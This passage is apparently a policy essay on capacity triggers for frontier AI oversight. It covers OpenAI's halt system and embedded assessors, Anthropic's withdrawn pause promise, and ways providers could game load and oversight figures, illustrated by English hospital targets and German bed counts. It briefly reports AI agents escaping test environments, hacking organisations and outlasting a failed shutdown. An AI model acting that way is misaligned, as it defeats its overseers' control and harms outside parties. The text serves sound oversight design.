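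OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI required staff to confirm that the fixes worked and attack the environment again to look for other gaps. The model that had escaped would not resume training, and OpenAI planned a new run to replace it.

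OpenAI's *Control Room* later described a central halt system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The infrastructure that runs the models carries out the stop, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program. If the Control Room fails, the models stop too. This is probably a more important improvement than the speed, because a failed shutdown on 20 September had left the agent running.

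Speeding up the halt itself would save little time. If detection takes 15 minutes and staff use their full 30 minutes to decide, the 35-second halt makes up about 1% of the total. A faster response would have to come from better detection, or from pausing first and investigating afterwards. Pausing a single research run causes little disruption, because the researchers lose at most an hour or two. Pausing every customer's agents would cause far more, so a provider needs a way to stop part of its load.

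### OpenAI's stage reviews

OpenAI set out its wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. A model starts in research, where staff isolate it from the internet. It can then move to internal use, where it may have access to staff messages and the company's source code, and finally to public release. Each move requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient.

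These reviews are much closer to a trigger than a general promise to be careful is, because everyone can see when a model moves from one stage to the next. But a change of stage is a poor measure of load. OpenAI cites scale as a reason for tighter research controls, and gives the example of 10,000 agents that worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. A later project could use 200,000 agents at the same stage without prompting another stage-based review.

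OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, makes a more promising proposal, that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. A reviewed load limit would fit easily into such a document. The company would have to state how many agents its evidence covers, and anyone could compare that with the number running.

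### Reports by the calendar

Anthropic relies more on dates, mainly through the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Dates have an advantage over thresholds because nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived.

However, a report is a weaker response than a review with the power to halt, because the company can conclude in a report that risks have risen without having to serve fewer customers. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy in February 2026, it said that outside experts would review the reports "in certain circumstances", with little or no redaction, and would publish their assessment of its reasoning. It added that its models did not yet require this outside review, although it was running pilots.

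A scheduled report would be a useful backstop for a capacity trigger. It could list the provider's current load, its reviewed limit and the date of its last review. If the provider had exceeded the limit without a new review, readers would find out within six months. That would be too late to prevent the overrun, but the disclosure could still embarrass the people responsible.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

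The same February revision is the clearest AI example of a company rewriting a trigger before it had to obey it. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards, and if it couldn't, it had promised to stop scaling, regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3 dropped that promise. The announcement explains at length why the company restructured the policy but never mentions the promise to stop. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the company "dialed back that language".

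Part of Anthropic's explanation is that its models had come close to some capability thresholds and the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, for example, the models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

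The other part is a collective-action argument. Anthropic expected that one company alone could not achieve some of the safeguards for its highest capability levels. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Under these conditions, if a careful company stops while others continue, the dangerous models still get built, possibly by people who take fewer precautions. Anthropic says it could have kept its old structure by defining the remaining safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

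The company deserves credit for that last point, since an openly weaker promise is better than a strong one with a hidden loophole. But critics reply, with good reason, that the promise was valuable because it applied when stopping was expensive. If a company withdraws it because of that expense, everyone has reason to expect it to withdraw its other promises too. And if each laboratory stops only when the others do, none of them has to stop first.

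Anthropic's record gives the critics some support. The company says its old policy forced it to develop better safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025, so by its own account a binding rule changed its behaviour at least once. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work without waiting for rivals and still launched its model within weeks. This suggests that a company can pause briefly on its own without much harm to itself, though nobody has tested a six-month pause.

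Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic argued that its commitment to safe scaling hadn't changed and that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. That is hard to accept without reservation because, as TechSpot reports, Anthropic has admitted that its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

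A load trigger avoids some of these difficulties. Staff can count agent-hours far more confidently than they can judge whether a model would help to build a weapon. Holding load at the reviewed limit also disrupts the company less than halting scaling, since it can keep training new models and serving existing customers. The company still loses some growth to competitors, so a smaller collective-action problem remains.

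A company could rewrite a load trigger just as easily, though. To guard against this, its policy could require six months' notice before it raises the threshold or lengthens the deadlines, while letting it tighten either at once. If load grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months, so a company that noticed the threshold approaching would usually cross it before a higher one took effect. The waiting period would still depend on the company's willingness to keep it, as with any voluntary policy, and a law would be firmer.

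### Slowing down together

If no laboratory wants to stop alone, the obvious answer is to coordinate. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, Siddiqui reports. The leading companies had already signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Altman also backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow development so that safeguards could catch up.

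Chatbot subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

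Public remarks in favour of caution are very different from a secret deal to raise prices, and the suit may well fail. But a joint limit on load would probably carry more legal risk than a joint pause in training. Antitrust law is particularly strict about agreements between competitors to restrict output, and these companies sell agent-hours. If four providers agreed to hold their load constant for three months, customers would face shortages and perhaps higher prices, whatever the providers' motive.

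A capacity trigger doesn't need such an agreement. Each provider can set a limit based on its own safety review and cap its load there. The limits would differ, and providers would reach them at different times, so a customer could usually buy from another provider. That is good for competition but weakens the trigger, because the work may move to a provider with a laxer review.

A legal duty on every provider would solve both problems. The companies would be obeying a government instead of one another, and none would lose customers for complying. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for something similar for the pace of development, combining collective action among laboratories with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. Members of Congress were stepping up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the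 Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A power to shut systems down would help in an emergency, but somebody would still have to decide when to use it, as Germany's state leaders did in March 2021.

### What outside assessors can compel

Until a law exists, outsiders may be the best check on a company that would rather overlook its own trigger. In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as "embedded assessors" that would work inside the company. They examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

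Each group works within an agreed scope and can publish its findings independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The arrangement also includes a dispute procedure, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI's safety framework still leaves decisions about safeguards to its leadership, so assessors who find a serious fault can report it and argue about it but cannot order a halt, which leaves publicity as their main power.

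Publicity had some effect in California, where the state released its projections after experts and businesses complained, but only on the day it lifted the order. An assessor who must negotiate over every sentence could also publish too late. A capacity trigger offers a way to avoid this delay because the most important facts can be stated briefly. The assessor could have an unconditional right to announce when an indicator crossed its threshold and whether the provider began a review on time. Neither fact reveals how a model works. If a company objects that they reveal its sales, the assessor could give load as a percentage of the reviewed limit.

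Employees can also help make sure a crossed threshold leads to a review. 日本時事新聞 reports that under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. A provider could give employees a similar right to notify the board and the assessor simultaneously when a trigger fires.

### Automatic rules and human judgement

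Germany's experience favours automatic triggers. When each state could choose how to respond to the threshold, the result was argument and delay, but the states acted uniformly once the law required a set response. Austin's experience supports discretion. The city changed its thresholds repeatedly as staffing fell and new variants arrived, and the old ones would have triggered restrictions too late. An automatic rule with a badly chosen threshold triggers the wrong response every time, and amending the law can take longer than the surge lasts.

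Automation can also malfunction, as OpenAI's shutdown did in September. A person eventually stopped that run, but someone could have stopped it two hours earlier. People and software make different mistakes, so the Control Room's approach is sensible. Staff decide when to intervene, software carries out the decision, and the models stop if the software breaks.

A capacity trigger should probably start a review automatically and leave the conclusions to people. Calling for a review takes little judgement and is the step people are most tempted to delay. Deciding whether a system is safe at 15 million agent-hours a day takes a great deal of judgement, which no formula can replace. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues leaned the same way, supporting closer scrutiny above a risk threshold but remaining neutral about an automatic ban.

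The hold on growth is harder to classify because it restricts customers before anyone has found a fault. But it only preserves the level the last review approved, and it ends as soon as the reviewers approve a higher one. A ban on the whole system would need far stronger evidence. The hold would still be unreasonable if the reviewers had set the limit carelessly low, which is another reason to let them grant small increases quickly.

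Some discretion to postpone a review is also reasonable. A provider might discover that a software error had doubled its count of agent-hours overnight. One named executive could then postpone the review for up to 14 days, after giving the board and the outside assessor a written reason. If load is growing fourfold a year, it rises by only about 5% in 14 days. If it is doubling every month, it rises by nearly 40%, so a fast-growing provider should have to hold its load steady throughout the postponement. A second postponement for the same crossing should need the reviewers' consent, so that the executive can't keep delaying the review alone.

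## Preventing gaming of the figures

A trigger at 7.1 million agent-hours a day gives a provider a reason to report 7.0 million. The provider then doesn't have to ignore the threshold or argue for a postponement, because the reported load never reaches it.

A provider can game a ratio such as load to oversight capacity in four ways. It can undercount its activity, overstate its capacity, move activity somewhere the rule doesn't cover, or hold the figure just below the threshold while the danger grows in a way the figure doesn't measure. The first two usually require deception, but the other two can be legal.

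### Goodhart's law in the English health service

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down when authorities start using it to steer people's behaviour. This effect, known as Goodhart's law, occurs because people change what they do once they know a figure will be used to control them.

England's health service tested the law on a large scale. From 2001 the government gave hospitals and ambulance services an annual star rating that depended heavily on a few targets, and managers who missed them risked public shaming or dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes large reported improvements. In 1999–2000 some ambulance services reached only 40% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, against a target of 75%. The target became part of the ratings in 2002–03,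 and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

Some of the reported improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In an accurate record, the number of calls falls gradually from one minute to the next. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine minutes. Services also applied the life-threatening category differently, with some putting fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in it and others more than 50%.

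The targets probably did some good as well. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, according to official figures. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. But nobody knows how much of England's improvement was real. In 2004–05, emergency departments reported that 96% of patients spent less than four hours there, while only 77% of patients in a survey said the same. Faulty memories might explain part of that gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

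In the studies that Bevan and Hood collected, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. The 7% figure comes from spot checks at 41 hospital organisations, which found reporting errors at 19 but deliberate misreporting at only three, so a wrong number is usually an honest mistake. Such checks were rare, and nobody systematically audited the data behind the ratings. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and point out that ministers had little reason to fill it, since good figures made them look successful too.

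An AI provider could lower its numerator without entering a false number. If it counted an agent and its helpers as one agent, a job run by 20 copies of the model would add one agent-hour per hour instead of 20. The safety review should therefore define what counts as one agent, and the provider should report tokens as well. At 50 tokens a second, an agent uses 180,000 tokens an hour. If the average number of tokens per agent-hour doubled while reported agent-hours stayed flat, the provider would have to explain why. It might have a good explanation, such as a new model that reasons for longer.

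### Fewer beds on paper

Germany's case concerned the denominator in the share of free intensive-care beds, which is the total number of those beds. From November 2020 the government paid hospitals to keep beds empty, but only where the local infection rate was high and less than 25% of the county's intensive-care beds were free. Hospitals received between €360 and €760 a day for each additional empty bed compared with 2019, and the scheme cost about €7 billion, according to *Hospital Capacity Reporting in Germany During COVID-19* (Reif and Schubert, 2023).

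Hospitals could influence the figure that determined whether they got paid. A bed counted as available only if it had staff and equipment, which outsiders could hardly check. In an average county, with 65 intensive-care beds, 48 patients would leave 26% of the beds free, and the hospitals would receive nothing. If they reported two fewer empty beds, the free share would fall to 24% and they would qualify for payment. Hospitals that failed to report lost some of the money, but nobody audited the reports for accuracy.

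In January 2021 the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, told the health ministry that it suspected some hospitals of reporting fewer beds than they had. The federal audit office made this suspicion public that June. Autorengruppe Thesenpapiere's *Bundesrechnungshof rechnet nach* (2021), a commentary by critics of the government's policy, quotes the audit at length. Hospitals had increasingly given responsibility for reporting to their financial control departments. Some states had asked the institute to change old figures for free beds, but only for periods in which the figures affected payments. The institute considered the data no longer fit for judging the state of the pandemic and advised the ministry to stop basing payments on them. The ministry told the institute to reject corrections that nobody could explain, but did not inform the states or the advisory board responsible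 for overseeing the payments.

The auditors wrote only that hospitals had "possibly" used their reports to reach the threshold sooner. The hospitals' association replied that there was no concrete evidence against any hospital (Deutsche Krankenhausgesellschaft's *DKG zu verzerrender Berichterstattung um Intensivbetten* (2021)). DIVI (2021), the intensive-care association behind the bed register, insisted that its figures had always been reliable. Both associations had an obvious interest in making these claims.

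Reif and Schubert looked for the cheating in data from 394 counties. If hospitals were under-reporting their beds, unusually many counties should have reported slightly under 25% of beds free. The number of reported beds should also have dropped once the infection rate qualified a county for payment, because under-reporting brought in money only after that point. They found neither pattern. They also simulated cheating to check that their method could detect it. When a quarter of the simulated counties were willing to hide up to 30% of their beds, a clear jump appeared just below the threshold.

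This is good evidence against widespread manipulation, but *No Evidence of Capacity Reporting Manipulation in Hospitals*, a summary from ZEW, the institute where Reif and Schubert work, acknowledges that isolated cases remain possible. Hospitals also had less reason to misreport than the size of the scheme suggests. On average only 21% of beds were free, so many counties qualified without false reports, and for much of the winter the government waived the bed condition where infection rates were very high. In counties with several hospitals, one hospital's false report might not have changed whether the county qualified.

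The auditors did find a definite failure in an earlier scheme, which paid €50,000 for each new intensive-care bed. The €681 million it cost should have added about 13,700 beds, but no official statistics show the increase, according to the Bundesrechnungshof's *pandemiebedingten Aufbau von Intensivbetten* (2024). The ministry had no reliable count of the beds that existed on 1 January 2020, and only some states asked hospitals for invoices, so it is impossible to say how many of the beds were new. An AI regulator could avoid this by collecting several months of figures on load and reviewers before announcing a threshold, while providers have less reason to distort them.

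### Houston's surge beds

The Texas Medical Center, a group of 21 hospitals in Houston, reported on 25 June 2020 that its regular intensive-care beds were 100% full. It then stopped updating that information for almost three days, according to The Texas Tribune. When the charts returned, eight of the usual 17 slides were missing. Many of them reappeared the next day with the same data and projections, but in a new layout that drew attention to the extra beds the hospitals could create (Becker's Hospital Review's *Texas Medical Center hit 100% ICU bed occupancy*). In July, as patient numbers approached a level the centre had labelled "unsustainable surge capacity", it renamed that level "Phase 2 Intensive Care Capacity" (Becker's Hospital Review's *Texas Medical Center removes ‘unsustainable surge capacity’ label from data charts*).

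Lina Hidalgo, the county's top elected official, called the timing "suspect". The centre's chief executive, William McKeon, replied that it constantly refined its data as doctors learned more about the virus (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Critics hit changed Houston ICU gauge*). The gap in updates had followed complaints by the state's governor, Greg Abbott, about negative headlines, though his spokespeople denied that he had suggested publishing less, according to Privacy International's *Houston hospitals stop updating key metrics after Governor Abbott complaints*.

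The centre made its situation look less alarming when the public most needed a steady measure, though none of this amounts to falsified data. Adding beds is a legitimate response to a surge. If a hospital with 100 beds and 100 patients opens 40 more beds, its occupancy falls from 100% to 71%, but whether patients are safer depends on who staffs the new beds. Some English hospitals had a target to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

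An AI provider could stretch its oversight capacity in the same way. Its 625 readers can cover 10 million agent-hours a day if each case takes half an hour. If managers cut the time to 15 minutes, the calculated capacity would double to 20 million. The provider might have given the readers better tools or only told them to hurry. Planting some sabotage among the cases would help show which, because rushed readers should catch less of it. The provider should also publish load and capacity separately, since nobody can tell from a ratio alone which of them changed.

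### Moving activity out of scope

The most serious harm Bevan and Hood describe occurred where the reported figures may have been accurate. A large English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Elsewhere, hospitals left patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of bringing them in, so those ambulances couldn't answer other calls.

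In AI, researchers have mostly studied gaming in rules on training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to build a more capable model without crossing the threshold.

| Technique | How it works | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains a finished model further, and the extra compute may not count | About 15% more compute is enough for a detectable general improvement |
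| Model reuse | A new model learns from the outputs or skills of an existing one | Up to about 10 times less training compute |
| Model expansion | The developer adds untrained parts to a trained model and trains the larger model | 20–76% less training compute |
| More inference | The model spends 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on each request | About 100 times less training compute |

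By the last estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26, which is ten times the European threshold. Beyond that point, extra inference usually stops helping, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. These figures are rough, because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments that weren't designed to measure how much training inference can replace. Ord's estimate, described earlier, implies a broadly similar ratio.

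A developer could also train a very large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos call the unreleased teacher an "incognito" model. They suggest that a student model should face the same duties as its teacher if the teacher is over the threshold. If the teacher is under it, they would lower the student's threshold tenfold. They would count fine-tuning compute only once it passes 15% of the original training compute, so that the thousands of people who make small adjustments to existing models aren't affected. European law already counts compute used for fine-tuning before release towards the total.

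Developers could use these loopholes, but Pistillo and Villalobos don't show that anybody has used them to avoid the law. Developers reuse and fine-tune models mainly because it saves money. Extra inference is also an expensive way to evade a rule, since the provider pays for it again with every request. A load trigger that counts tokens or inference compute would detect much of this extra inference, because it raises the count. The other three techniques can make a model more capable without raising load, so a provider would need the capability tests to detect them.

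A load trigger also depends on what is counted, and load outside the count can grow unnoticed. A company that serves 9 million agent-hours a day could divide them equally among three subsidiaries, each of which would report 3 million. It could spread the work over several cloud companies, none of which would see the total. If the reviewed load limit applied to one version of a model, a small update with a new version number could reset the count. A company could also leave out its own staff's agents. With 6.5 million agent-hours for customers and 1.5 million for internal research, it would report only 6.5 million when the real load was 8 million.

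Companies usually split load for ordinary reasons, including tax, local law and the need for a backup if one cloud fails. A rule against splitting it would therefore do more harm than one that adds the parts together.

### Just below the line

Export controls on chips show how a company can design a product around a threshold. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded two limits at once, one on computing speed and one on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that computed just as fast but had its data link slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the government dropped the limit on data links and relied on computing performance instead. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rule. It computed much more slowly than the company's best chips, but its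 fast memory made it well suited to running finished models.

Nvidia did this openly and within the law. The first rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so the company could easily comply by changing whichever feature mattered less to its customers. A safety trigger that required both high load and high capability scores would have the same weakness, and it would also miss dangers, as calculated earlier.

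A provider that really holds its load at 7.0 million agent-hours is running a system that the last review covered, as the reviewers wanted, so it isn't cheating. The figure becomes misleading if the provider stays there by giving each agent harder tasks and wider permissions, or by moving the excess to a subsidiary. A cluster of readings just below the threshold is therefore a reason to check what else has changed.

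The baseline can be gamed too. Soviet factory managers avoided beating their targets by much, because planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. Under a rule that calls for a review at 1.41 times the last reviewed load, an AI provider would have the opposite incentive, to inflate its load just before a review ends. Suppose its load is then 9 million agent-hours a day, which puts the next threshold at 12.7 million. A week of free use could raise the load to 10 million and the next threshold to 14.1 million, delaying the next review by about four weeks at fourfold annual growth. Basing the threshold on the average load over the three months before the review would remove most of the benefit.

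### Checks and what they cost

No single check works against all four kinds of gaming.

| Check | Works best against | Main cost | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals across affiliates, clouds and model versions | Splitting load | Companies must disclose who owns what and share confidential figures | Unrelated companies running the same openly released model |
| Comparison with bills and power use | Undercounting | Auditors need access to accounts and engineers to interpret them | Internal use that nobody bills, and small discrepancies |
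| Random audit | False entries and changed definitions | Staff time and some risk to customers' privacy | Cheating on only a few days a year |
| A second indicator | Holding one figure down while risk grows | More false alarms | Errors in logs that both indicators share |
| An unpublished margin | Staying just below the line | Some reviews start early | False figures |
| Penalties | Deliberate fraud | Staff may hide honest mistakes | Anything that nobody detects |

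Combining affiliates' figures is the simplest of these measures to write into law. California's SB 53 already combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates to decide whether the developer counts as large. Cloud companies could keep the records, a role that researchers have proposed for them in overseeing training. Ansari points out that this role is harder to perform for inference. A training run usually has one large, identifiable customer who commits to a long job, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software.

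Bills are useful because a company has reason to report them truthfully. A provider wants its load to look small to a safety regulator but large to its investors, and understating its sales could get it into trouble with tax and securities authorities. The German auditors similarly recommended basing payments on figures that the hospitals being paid couldn't influence, such as hospitalisation rates. Few AI figures are wholly outside the provider's influence, but a cloud company's invoice comes close.

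Power readings are a weaker check. Suppose serving takes 40% of a site's electricity and training takes 60%. If the provider understates its serving load by a fifth, only 8% of the site's electricity is unaccounted for, and the provider can attribute it to training. The check works much better at a site used only for serving.

The chance that a random audit catches false figures depends mainly on how often the provider falsifies them. If a provider falsifies its load on one day in ten, an auditor who recounts the raw logs for 12 random days a year has a 72% chance of picking at least one false day. If it does so on only five days a year, the chance falls to 15%. The auditor can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from days when reported load was close to the threshold. Ansari warns that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does,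 but the auditor can usually count requests and tokens without reading what customers wrote.

Site visits find problems that logs don't record. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspection teams rarely left without a useful tip from staff. An AI assessor who talks to the readers might learn in an afternoon that managers have told them to hurry. But visits take up skilled people's time, and they depend on staff knowing about the problem and feeling safe mentioning it.

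Bevan and Hood also favour some uncertainty about how the authorities will measure performance. One of their examples is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him by 1988. But they argue that if he had known the method and its threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it.

Secrecy has drawbacks, as California's hidden projections showed, but a regulator can publish the procedure and keep only the exact threshold secret. For the imaginary provider, an auditor could draw a threshold at random between 6.4 and 7.1 million agent-hours a day, seal it, and reveal it once load has crossed it. The provider would know the range and could prepare, but it couldn't deliberately keep its load just below a threshold it didn't know. At fourfold annual growth, the review would start at most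 four weeks earlier than with a threshold of 7.1 million, and about two weeks earlier on average.

The lower the chance of detection, the larger the penalty has to be. If a dishonest report saves a provider the $10 million cost of a review and the audit has a 72% chance of catching it, the fine must exceed about $14 million to make cheating unprofitable. With a 15% chance, it must exceed about $67 million. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would be too low even if the audit caught every false report, unless the damage to the company's reputation made up the difference.

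Heavy fines could also discourage people from admitting mistakes, and regulators rely on such admissions. Auditors examined nine English hospital organisations that had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists and found that four had identified the problem themselves. A regulator could waive the fine for an error that a provider reports promptly and corrects, and save the largest fines for deliberate falsification. A provider might then pretend to discover its errors just before an audit, so repeated corrections should count against it.

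None of these checks covers an openly released model that other people run on their own hardware. Cloud companies could report the load they host, but not what runs in a private data centre or on a home computer. Reviewers therefore have to assume, before such a model is released, that its use may grow without limit.

### Signs of gaming

Each of the signs below can have an innocent explanation. Reif and Schubert found spikes at exactly 25% and 50% of beds free because hospitals with few beds often produce those fractions. One sign justifies a question to the provider, and several together justify a recount from the raw logs.

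- Daily load bunches just below the threshold, and the provider has announced no usage cap that would explain it.
- Reported agent-hours stay flat while tokens, customers' bills or power use rise.
- The provider changes what counts as an agent, a reader or a flagged case shortly before a threshold.
- Corrections to old figures nearly always help the provider, or cover only the days that affect a trigger.
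- Charts disappear or acquire new labels as a figure approaches its limit.
- Oversight capacity rises without a matching rise in the payroll, or the time spent on each case falls suddenly.
- Work moves to a new subsidiary, cloud company or model version soon before load would have crossed the threshold.
- An uncounted category, such as internal use, grows much faster than the counted total.
- Load jumps in the last weeks of a review and falls back once the reviewers have recorded the new baseline.
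- The finance or sales department takes over the reporting from the engineers who run the service.
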